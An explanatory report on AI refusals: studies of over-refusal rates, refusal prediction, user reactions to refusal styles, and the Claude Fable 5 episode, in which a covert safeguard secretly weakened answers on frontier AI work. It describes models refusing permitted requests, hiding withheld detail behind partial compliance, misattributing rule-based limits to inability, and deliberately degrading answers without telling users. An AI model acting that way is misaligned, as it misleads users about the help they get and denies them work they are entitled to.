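Some of those requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to break into computers, which gives a model a separate reason to decline. When Pattison and colleagues excluded these requests, models still refused 59.6 percent of the time. In more than half of all refusals in the good cases, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience and then declined anyway. That share is probably an overestimate, because the model that graded the replies marked them as containing such discussion more often than the human reviewers did.

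These results suggest that something other than the stated moral judgement often decides whether a model helps, but they do not show that the moral reason is false. A company may ban help with fraud because fraud hurts people, so a model that cites the harm is giving the reason for the rule. Li and colleagues accept that ethics and policy overlap in this way. A user who reads only the moral reason can still misjudge who made the decision. She may think the model has judged her personally and argue with it, when a company had already decided the outcome.

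### Blocks that the model did not make

In the study by Li and colleagues, safety filters outside the model blocked 58 of the 3,200 attempts, or just under 2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 each had 19 blocks, almost 10 percent of the prompts sent to each model, while the downloadable Llama and Qwen models had none. The researchers left these cases out of their taxonomy because there was no text to classify.

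*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* classifies refusals by their apparent source. An error message or a pre-written reply suggests a guardrail outside the model, while a refusal in the model's usual style suggests that the model wrote it. This distinction is useful to users because a reply that never varies with the question is probably not the model's own account of anything.

Asking the model about a block afterwards may not help, because the model has no information about what the filter did unless the product adds a record of the block to the conversation. The model can still give a fluent explanation, such as that the request was harmful or that the model lacked some data. After a handoff to another model, the user may even be asking the substitute about a request that the original model was prevented from answering.

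In Lee's conversation, by contrast, Model-Z said that a filter above it detected words and patterns, and that it could not change this filter. Companies do use such filters, so the description may be accurate. But a model could give the same description from general knowledge of AI products, without any evidence that a filter had acted in that conversation.

### How well models predict their own refusals

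Researchers can check whether a model accurately predicts its refusals more easily than whether it accurately explains them. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests on sensitive topics, with paraphrases. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation that didn't include the prediction. Gondil compared each prediction with the model's actual response.

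Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0 percent, GPT-5.2 88.9 percent and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0 percent. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 79 percent on borderline requests, which a model refused on some tries and answered on others. Users would most want a reliable forecast for these requests. The models' confidence ratings did not always help identify errors, since GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80 percent of its wrong predictions.

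Gondil also measured how well each model could tell its future refusals from its future answers, apart from any general leaning towards predicting one or the other. The measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, the false alarm rate is the share of actual answers that it wrongly expected to refuse, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Invented numbers show why this can differ from accuracy. A model with a 99 percent hit rate and a 30 percent false alarm rate scores about 2.85, while one with 90 and 10 percent scores about 2.56. But if the models refuse 30 of 100 requests and answer 70, the higher-scoring model is right about 79 times and the other 90 times. Llama had this problem. It scored 3.29 against GPT-5.2's 2.40, yet was less accurate because it expected to refuse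 far too often.

A model may be highly accurate on clear cases without having any special access to itself, because an outside observer could also guess that most models will refuse to explain how to build a weapon but will answer a question about the weapon's history. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) reports worse results, with even the most capable models of the time struggling to predict their own behaviour, including how likely they were to refuse. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

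Predicting a refusal is also different from explaining it. Someone may know that she sneezes every April without knowing which pollen is to blame.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted what another model would do, with and without its explanation of its own behaviour. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they contain real information about how a model decides. But even the best ones corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, and explanations that improve predictions on average can still be wrong about a particular refusal.

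Training might improve these accounts, but suitable examples are scarce. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to explain how background information would change its willingness to help. For example, one prompt said that the user worked for a children's homework club, and another said that the user taught sex education to adults. Such details hardly ever turned an answer into a refusal, so the training data contained very few such changes and the model never learned to predict them.

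### Limits that models do not notice

Models are often worse at recognising what they cannot do. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle needs almost no outside knowledge, and the researchers could make it as hard as they liked. Models of all sizes kept attempting puzzles beyond their ability instead of declining. Two of them, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2, declined more readily when the instructions encouraged them to admit ignorance.

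If this pattern holds for other work, an assistant that cannot find the fault in the programmer's code is more likely to offer a confident list of wrong suggestions than to say the problem is too hard. She can therefore infer little from the lack of such an admission. The 40 percent in the earlier calculation applied only to refusals, and many failures of ability do not lead to a refusal.

Models can also claim abilities they lack. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) studied eight language models in roles that involve looking after people. A model cast as a flight attendant's AI assistant told a passenger it would gently fan their arm with its hand.

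## How users react to refusals for inability and for policy

Users react to the wording of a refusal before they know its cause, which they may never learn. They might still mind a policy more than an inability, since someone chose the policy. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to study reactions to both. It included one study of denials caused by a language model's technical limits and another of denials caused by social policies restricting its answers. The sample was small, about 105 people according to *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a later study of refusals in real conversations.

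Both studies compared four styles of denial. The baseline was a brief denial with no reason. The factual style added facts, the diverting style redirected the conversation, and the opinionated style added a view. Participants found the baseline more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

These results rank styles of denial, but they don't show whether inability or policy frustrates users more. Each kind of limit had its own study, so a difference in frustration between the two could come from the requests. If participants had asked for a live football score in the technical study and a cruel joke in the policy study, people might have been more annoyed about the score because they wanted it more. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to keep the request and the wording the same and change only what participants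 learn about the reason. Most later experiments have tested one kind of limit at a time.

### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals for inability with a much larger sample. In February 2026 they showed 599 adults in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, with prepared answers that appeared on screen as if being typed. Some answers were correct and others were hallucinations (plausible but false statements). One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw either two or four, with or without a reason. The refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question", and the reason was that the system had found conflicting information or too little relevant information.

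On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, unexplained refusals scored 1.23 among people who saw two and 1.24 among people who saw four. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.91 in the group with two refusals but only to 1.41 in the group with four, an increase small enough to be due to chance. People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

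Although people disliked refusals, all five groups gave the system similar overall ratings for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The exception was people who scored high on a short questionnaire measuring the need for definite answers. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes did.

Participants also rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate or confident than those of a system that answered everything. A doctor who sometimes admits that she does not know may seem more believable when she does give a diagnosis, but participants did not extend this reasoning to the AI. They did notice the uncertainty in the refusals, which they saw as less confident than the answers.

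Participants in the experiment did not choose the questions, and they lost nothing when they got no answer. Nahar and colleagues also assigned the reasons for refusal, so no participant saw the true reason a model had not answered. The results therefore concern how people respond to a claim of inability, whether or not the claim is true.

### Refusals of sensitive requests

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, looked at requests that a safety rule might catch. They recruited 480 adults in the United States and gave each one a motive to imagine for every request. A question about lighting a fire without matches, for example, came either from a camper or from someone who might need to destroy evidence. Each participant saw eight prepared replies. Four answered in full, and the other four held something back, each in a different way. This gave 3,840 evaluations of five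 response styles:

- **Direct refusal** declines without a reason.
- **Explained refusal** declines and gives a reason.
- **Redirection** declines and offers related information on a safer topic.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information and does not mention that anything is missing.
- **Full compliance** answers the request.

The table shows ratings on scales from 1 to 7, worked out from the regression figures that Zheng and colleagues report.

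| Style | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. They use the full answer as the baseline. Frustration was 2.85 points above that baseline after a direct refusal but only 1.11 points above it after partial compliance, or about 61 percent less added frustration. The frustration rating itself fell by about a third, from 5.15 to 3.41. Partial compliance was still clearly worse than a full answer, but it was the best of the four ways to hold back on every measure in the table.

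The style of the reply also affected moral judgements. Participants rated how well the reply balanced helpfulness against possible harm, given their assigned motive. Style accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in these ratings, and motive for almost none. This may be partly because people generally like helpful replies, since participants rated the full answer most appropriate even though half of the full answers went to participants assigned a harmful motive.

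Motive also explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction and frustration. Both were much more closely related to whether a reply matched what participants expected the chatbot to share. But each participant rated the match and their satisfaction on the same form, so someone who disliked a reply may have marked it down on both.

Frustration differed modestly by motive, which the averages don't show. Summing the coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' more detailed model shows that a direct refusal left people with a harmless motive about half a point more frustrated than people with a harmful one. After partial compliance, the two groups were almost equally frustrated. Zheng and colleagues describe refused users with harmful motives as the more negative group, but that reading leaves out the model's separate term for whether the reply suited the motive. Participants were also playing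 a part, and a real camper with wet matches might care much more about the answer than a participant assigned that role.

The two experiments, one on inability and the other on policy, can be roughly compared by converting both satisfaction scales to 0–100. Unexplained refusals then score about 6 in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues and about 18 in the one by Zheng and colleagues. Giving a reason adds about 17 points in the first, when refusals were rare, and about 13 in the second. An explanation seems to help by a similar amount for both kinds of limit.

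The lower score for inability does not show that people mind inability more than policy. A refusal to answer an ordinary factual question may surprise people more than a refusal to discuss something sensitive. The unexplained refusals also had almost the same wording in both experiments, so someone who read "I'm unable to answer that question" after a question about health may well have assumed that a rule was responsible.

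### Partial compliance and safe completions

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. A chatbot asked how to light a fire without matches might explain that most methods use friction or focused sunlight and that the results depend on the weather, but leave out the steps without saying "I can't". Zheng and colleagues note that people do much the same out of politeness when a plain no would strain the relationship.

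Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and found that they rarely used partial compliance, and used it less often than any other way of holding back. The researchers sent each model 485 requests in three versions, with no motive, a harmless motive and a harmful one, and had GPT-4o sort the 1,455 replies from each model into the five styles. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 leaned towards direct refusals, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet towards redirection. The researchers suspect that partial compliance was rare partly because of training, since reward models often scored it poorly.

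The style has probably become more common since then. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged but helped when a request had both harmless and harmful uses. Its requests differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, so comparing the two results can't establish a trend, but OpenAI's move to safe completions also suggests one. A benchmark that sorts every reply into "refused" or "answered" misses this behaviour.

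OpenAI's safe completions may openly state what they leave out, but Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o not to mention any refusal or limitation when it wrote the partial replies for their user study. Their results therefore do not show whether people like partial replies because they get some information or because they do not see an explicit refusal. A reply that gave the general principles of fire-lighting and said that a safety rule excluded the details would have separated these explanations, but none of the five styles tested did this.

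Redirection comes closest to such a reply, because it declines but also offers information. It left people over a point more frustrated than partial compliance did. The open refusal might have annoyed them. But redirection also moves to a safer topic, while partial compliance stays on the subject, so people may have found the information less relevant.

Participants partly overlooked what the vague replies left out. When Zheng and colleagues asked how far the chatbot had complied, partial compliance scored only 1.34 points below a full answer, while a direct refusal scored 4.18 points below. The survey also asked how open the reply seemed about its decisions on what to disclose. Partial compliance got 4.41, slightly more than the 4.25 for a refusal that gave its reason, even though the partial reply hid its limits.

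The gap of 0.16 points is small, and people who like a reply may rate it generously on everything. Even so, a high transparency rating evidently does not mean users know something is missing. The restricted style that people like best can also leave them with the wrong explanation. If the programmer with the travel site asks about her training pipeline and gets a pleasant overview without the useful details, she sees no refusal and may mistake a policy limit for a capability limit. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether people make this mistake, but the ratings in their study suggest it would be easy to make.

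### Feeling judged by a refusal

Besides explaining why a system refused to help, users may infer what it thinks of them. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, found several examples of this among people who use language models for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted both flat denials and replies that steer the conversation elsewhere as refusals.

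One man was talking with a model about how alcohol affects people as they age, and mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The model replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side, and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given it. He also felt it was treating him like a child, because he already knew that doctors existed.

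Another participant used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide. She was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the system told her it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do. She found its offer to discuss fiction instead insulting and blamed Western assumptions built into the system. A third participant recalled feeling shame the first time a chatbot told her it could not talk about something.

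These people inferred more than the refusal showed, although their reactions are understandable. A classifier has no opinion of the user, and a model may give the same medical disclaimer to anyone who mentions alcohol and tiredness. The refusal also doesn't show whether anyone stores or reads the conversation. But some wording does encourage such inferences. Li and colleagues list some forms of refusal that present the request as wrong, and others that treat the user as vulnerable and express concern.

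The professionals worried most about users who were already in distress. One clinician predicted that a hopeless or depressed person would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". This is not a patient's report, but it shows how a person's state of mind could lead them to infer a reason that the text doesn't give. A calmer user might see the same refusal as a clumsy safety feature.

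People also revised their explanations over time. One user became angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and felt he was losing a friend. He later thought it had done the right thing. In the survey, users and professionals rated the effects of refusals in a set of scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The short-term effects averaged 3.49 and the long-term effects 4.07, which is close to neutral.

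The interviews, with only six users, show which inferences people can make but not how often they make them. Only 13 of the 32 survey respondents had met a refusal while looking for support. The scenarios came from news reports and Reddit posts, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge lean towards bad experiences. People in distress may also read more into a reply than programmers who want their code fixed.

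One participant disagreed with the pattern in the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected. She preferred hard refusals because users can easily recognise them and know that something they wrote has triggered the system. She said soft refusals could feel gentler to newcomers, but that regular users came to see them as camouflage that made it harder to work out what was happening.

Her remark may explain why she differs from the participants in the experiment. They saw each style of refusal only once, so they had little chance to learn what a vague reply might conceal. Nahar and colleagues found that giving a reason helped less when refusals were more frequent. Ratings of single replies may therefore overstate how well a gentle style works for someone who sees it every day.

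The same participant also liked a message from the companion app Replika, which apologised and said it was still learning how to talk about the topic. Tang and colleagues found that users generally preferred refusals that blamed the system's limits rather than something the user had done. Such wording resembles the excuses people make to each other, and it may be true. But if the real cause is a rule, "still learning" presents a lasting policy as a temporary lack of skill, and a user who believes it may come back later to see whether the app has improved.

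### The causes users believed

These studies measured reactions to refusals, but none asked participants why they thought the system had declined. Wester and colleagues measured frustration, usefulness, appropriateness and relevance. Zheng and colleagues asked ten questions after each reply, covering feelings, ethics, compliance and expectations. These ratings would not show whether a participant's explanation was correct. Someone could be frustrated by a refusal that they correctly attributed to a rule, or content with a vague reply that they wrongly attributed to a lack of knowledge.

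Nahar and colleagues came closest to asking participants what they thought caused a refusal. At the end of the experiment, participants responded to nine statements about AI refusals, including one that described a refusal as a sign of failure. People who had seen refusals with reasons gave less negative responses overall. But the researchers averaged responses to this statement with responses to five others, including ones about frustration and loss of interest, so the result does not show that fewer people saw refusals as failures. The word "failure" also doesn't identify a cause, since a user might mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that the company had made it too cautious.

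In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show everyone the same request and the same vague reply, but tell one group that a rule might apply, tell another that the model was weak on the subject, and tell a third nothing. Each person would then divide 100 points among inability, an open rule and a hidden purpose. The third group's answers would show what people assume from the text alone, and comparing the other two groups with it would show how much a little information changes those assumptions.

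Surveys provide some indirect evidence. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked users of AI chat assistants what frustrated them and labelled 26 of the 170 replies (15.3 percent) as complaints about censorship, which included excessive refusals and blocks on creative work. These complaints were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these users probably blamed policy, since people who complain that a system refuses too much presumably think it could have helped. The figure does not show how common that belief is, because a user who mistook a policy limit for a lack of knowledge would have complained about something else or not at all.

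What users do after a refusal is another clue to how they explain it. Kireyev used two public collections of conversations with 15 language models to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request. The same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered nearly identical messages. Much of that difference comes from the model's random choice of words, so the comparison works somewhat like an experiment.

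The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, users seemed somewhat more likely to write again after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decrease. Kireyev traced this apparent increase to persistent users who repeated their request.

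Users who leave after a refusal may explain it differently from those who retry. A user who thinks the model lacks the ability has a reason to give up, as Weiner's work suggests, while one who suspects an oversensitive rule has a reason to rephrase the request. But a user might equally leave because she is offended, or retry because she thinks the model misunderstood her. Kireyev counted refusals for safety, policy and capability together, so we cannot tell from the logs whether users respond differently to each.

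## Suspicions of hidden intent, and when they were right

Some users blame a weak answer on the company secretly making it worse on purpose, rather than on a lack of skill or an open rule. They may suspect it of throttling the service, which means saving money by giving each request less computation or a cheaper model. They may also suspect it of censoring a subject, steering people towards something it sells, or withholding help from possible rivals to protect its business.

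These accusations are right only if the system could have done better, someone chose to make it do worse, and the user did not know. A bug doesn't qualify because nobody chose it, and neither does a fallback the user can see.

The last condition is less clear than it looks, because a company can describe a practice in a public document without telling users when the practice affects a particular answer. Someone who has read the document then knows that answers can be secretly weakened, but not whether hers was. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was largely about this difference between disclosing a practice and disclosing each use of it.

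### Folk theories

Social media users had the same problem before chatbots were common. When a photographer whose pictures usually get 200 likes posts one that gets 15, she may suspect shadowbanning, in which a platform hides or demotes someone's posts without telling them. But the picture may have been dull, or the platform may have changed its ranking formula for everyone, and she can't tell which explanation is right because she sees only the number of likes.

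Researchers call the explanations people form in this position folk theories, meaning informal accounts of how a system works, based on personal experience, other people's stories and whatever the company says. People act on these theories, for example by avoiding certain words or asking a friend to check whether a post is visible. The theories can also be correct. Platforms do demote some posts, though it is unclear whether this happened to the photographer.

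A theory about a secret penalty is hard to refute because it fits both the lack of a notice and a denial, just as a theory of covert weakening fits a denial. Even a truthful denial can leave room for doubt, since a platform could say that it hides nobody's posts while its ranking system places some so low that few people see them.

Chatbot users have similar theories. Chinese users call it *jiangzhi* (降智, roughly "lowered intelligence") when a model seems to have become more stupid. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, describes such complaints as regularly appearing within days of a new model's release, and mentions a shortage of computing power and deliberate restriction as possible causes. Users elsewhere have presumably suspected that answers get worse at busy hours, since Anthropic has explicitly denied it.

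A chatbot user can easily repeat the same request, but the photographer can't do that with a picture her followers have already seen. However, the photographer can compare a number with her usual one, while the chatbot user has to judge for herself whether an answer is worse than last month's.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. Ready drew attention to a passage about frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced language models. If users asked for help with pretraining pipelines, systems for training a model across many machines, or AI chip design, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the request or adjusting the model. Users would not see this safeguard, whereas Anthropic had chosen a visible fallback for cybersecurity, biology and distillation.

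Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes another assurance from the passage: "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests." That was misleading at best for anyone whose request the safeguard caught, because Anthropic had arranged for them to get a less helpful answer that would still look helpful.

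This was covert weakening, although Anthropic had announced it. Nobody uncovered it by noticing bad answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the protests began within hours of the release and centred on the paragraph in the card. The case therefore shows that a leading developer was willing to weaken answers secretly, but is no evidence that users can tell when this happens.

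Checking the model's name would not have helped either. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the card had ruled that out. A user who relied on that description would have been wrongly reassured when she confirmed that Fable 5 had written her answer.

#### Anthropic's reasons

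Anthropic explained the restriction in the card. It worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. In particular, it did not want to help other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

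None of this explains why the safeguard had to be invisible. Anthropic addressed that only after the protests, in a statement from its developer account quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

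If every blocked request produces a notice, a user trying to get round the rule can try ten wordings and learn which of them get through. A developer who expects this has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Without a notice, that user cannot tell a weakened answer from an ordinary poor one, so she learns much less from ten attempts. Unfortunately, an honest customer whose request the safeguard has caught by mistake cannot tell the difference either.

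A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that national security was another reason for the restriction. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up, for instance by optimizing their own chips.

#### The critics

The most direct attack on the secrecy came from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, however frustrating. But he wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model for work in his own field, building AI models. He also worried that a model might next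 secretly manipulate a workplace whose use of AI it judged unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had not done this.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, worried about the effect on the wider debate. Goldman quotes him as saying that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed that the leading company instead stop using its best model for such work and let everyone else use it. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked a model that would become "a bit dumb" about the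 AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower, so the restriction should have affected medical research only through false alarms, but a researcher could not have recognized one.

Some prominent users were not very concerned. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, praised the model's performance and said little about the restrictions.

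#### The reversal

By June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would get the same visible fallback as those about cybersecurity and biology. The spokesperson also warned that harmless requests might set off the classifiers more often while the company refined them.

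Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog on June 11. The company also removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier safeguard, and kept the earlier version only as background to a section on the model's welfare. Readers of the revised card will learn that a previous version existed, but have to find the original wording in other people's quotations.

The change dealt with the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Interconnects added a note crediting Anthropic for the quick correction but saying it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred the company to drop this whole category of refusals.

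#### Safety or business?

Users who suspected Anthropic of protecting its business had some grounds. The restriction made it harder to build rival models, and a heading in the revised card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Lambert argued that if safety had been the real priority, Anthropic would have used a visible classifier, as it did for biology.

Anthropic's point about probing explains how a company sincerely worried about safety could prefer an invisible barrier. But Anthropic was able to promise a visible version within about a day, though with more false alarms, so secrecy seems to have been a way to launch sooner with fewer complaints rather than a technical necessity.

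The two motives can also coexist. A company that believes its rivals are careless will see slowing them down as good for both safety and sales, and public statements can't show which mattered more. In any case, Anthropic had published a purpose for the restriction. But it gave no sign of when the restriction was active, so outside evaluators also could not be sure what they were testing.

### Complaints with other causes

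In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported answers that were worse or less consistent than usual. According to *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), an article on the software news site InfoQ, the problem looked like normal variation at first but came from three separate bugs. In the worst hour, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

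Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, gives dates for two of the bugs. One affected a small share of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and its effect grew from August 29. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected the older Opus 3. Two people using the same model on the same day could therefore have had different experiences, and users who complained in mid-August could have been right well before the company had an explanation.

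Anthropic wrote in the log that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand or other factors. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes a more specific denial from the company's later postmortem (a published analysis of what went wrong), which also rules out time of day and server load as reasons.

Outsiders could not inspect the servers, so these denials rest mainly on Anthropic's word. The company backed them with some details, including embarrassing admissions and dates that anyone could compare with the complaints. These details make its account of the bugs believable but do not rule out other causes.

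The complaints about Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, in spring 2026 came from the three changes described earlier: a lower effort setting, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning and an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests did not show that the instruction lowered coding quality. Anthropic explains that each change affected a different part of its traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad and erratic decline.

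Anthropic says it explained the lower effort setting in a message inside the product, so Goldman's description of these changes as rolled out "quietly" is only partly fair. When users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, the company added notices at startup and a control for changing the setting. Most people stayed on medium effort anyway. Some were probably happy with faster answers, but others may have missed the messages or not connected them with the quality of their code, which would have left them with the wrong explanation despite the disclosure.

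The bug kept discarding text that the system would otherwise have reused, and Anthropic believes this also made some users reach their usage limits faster. Paying customers who saw the assistant become forgetful and use up their allowance early might well have suspected a scheme to sell them more.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, collected far better evidence than most. InfoQ (2026) reports that she analysed 6,852 of the assistant's session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (steps such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem before changing the code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match closely. Her data made a strong case that something had changed, though logs of the assistant's behaviour could not show whether anyone wanted the result.

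In the same account, published in April, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than two months later, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to make some answers worse. The statement may have been accurate when it appeared, and the company could reply that limiting help on one subject is different from degrading a model. But users who read it as a promise about the answers they would get were mistaken, and they have reason to give similar statements less weight in future.

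#### GPT-6 Astra

The September 2026 complaints about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are harder to judge. 快科技 reported on September 15 that early praise had given way to complaints within days. Chinese-language users seemed to be affected most, and many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a cheaper model. Users abroad had trouble connecting. The outlet blamed a shortage of computing power but cited no statement from OpenAI.

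OpenAI released an update to its apps that day, and some users said it helped but didn't fix the problem. If they were right, at least part of the problem was in the software around the model. But their impressions could also reflect chance, or relief that the company had done something. Someone who buys access through a reseller could also suspect the reseller of substituting a cheaper model.

Users had also devised tests. Some asked Astra when its knowledge ended, or had it draw a cormorant riding a bicycle. Others used a web page that set three random challenges and analysed the answers. Language models tend to have recognizable habits when asked for random numbers, so an unusual pattern might reveal a different model.

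Such a test can be useful, but it is easy to trust too much. Suppose it is right 95 percent of the time and a company has rerouted 2 percent of users. If 1,000 users try it, the test correctly flags 19 of the 20 who were rerouted and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. Only 19 of the 68 people flagged, or about 28 percent, would have been rerouted. Even a correct result would not show whether the company was saving money, coping with an outage or applying a safety rule.

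The table compares what users suspected or objected to with the causes that became known. For the 2025 bugs, the suspicion is inferred from Anthropic's denials.

| Case | What users believed | What was found | Deliberate? | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Anthropic was cutting quality to cope with demand | Three infrastructure bugs | No | Afterwards |
| Claude Code, lower effort, March 2026 | The assistant had become less intelligent | A lower default setting, to cut waiting | Yes, with slightly weaker answers as an accepted cost | At the time, in the product |
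| Claude Code, lost reasoning, March 2026 | The assistant had become forgetful | A bug | No | Afterwards |
| Claude Code, short answers, April 2026 | The assistant had become worse at coding | An instruction to write less | The instruction, yes; the harm, no | Afterwards |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic was secretly weakening help with AI research | A covert safeguard, as the card described | Yes | In the card, but not in the answers |
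| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI was rerouting or throttling users | No established cause | Unknown | Unknown |

In the Claude cases, users who said that something had changed were right every time, but those who said that the company wanted their answers to be worse were right only about Fable 5. The table probably makes users look more accurate than they are, because these are famous cases and unfounded complaints rarely lead to a published investigation. It may also omit covert weakening that no company has admitted.

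### How many weak answers could a covert safeguard explain?

The existence of a covert safeguard doesn't mean that it caused a particular weak answer. Suppose the safeguard touches a share *c* of requests and always produces a weak answer, while a share *e* of the remaining requests go wrong through ordinary error. Then:

share of weak answers due to the safeguard = c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × e)

With Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 percent for *c* and an invented ordinary error rate of 5 percent, the result is about 0.6 percent. In a million requests, the safeguard would cause 300 weak answers, and ordinary error would cause nearly 50,000. If users suspected sabotage in one in ten weak answers, chosen more or less at random, they would be right about 30 times out of 5,000.

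The safeguard explains a much larger share of weak answers for people who work near the restricted subject. In a field where it affects 1 percent of requests and 10 percent of the rest fail anyway, it explains about 9 percent of weak answers. That share could be much higher for the few organizations where Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated. The safeguard would affect 3 percent of their requests if they sent 1 percent of all traffic, and 30 percent if they sent only 0.1 percent.

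| Who is asking | Requests touched | Ordinary failures | Weak answers due to the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.03% | 5% | 0.6% |
| All users, if the true reach were ten times the estimate | 0.3% | 5% | 6% |
| People in one affected field | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Affected organizations, if they send 1% of traffic | 3% | 10% | 24% |
| Affected organizations, if they send 0.1% of traffic | 30% | 10% | 81% |

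Only the 0.03 percent figure comes from Anthropic, and the other inputs are assumptions. The results are somewhat high because a safeguard will not weaken every answer it applies to, and some of those answers would have been weak anyway.

Lambert and a novelist could therefore look at equally poor answers from Fable 5 in its first days and reasonably reach different conclusions. Someone who designed training systems for large language models had to consider covert weakening, while the novelist could almost ignore it. The programmer with the travel site falls in between, because her questions about a training pipeline resemble the restricted ones but her small ranking model was not the target.

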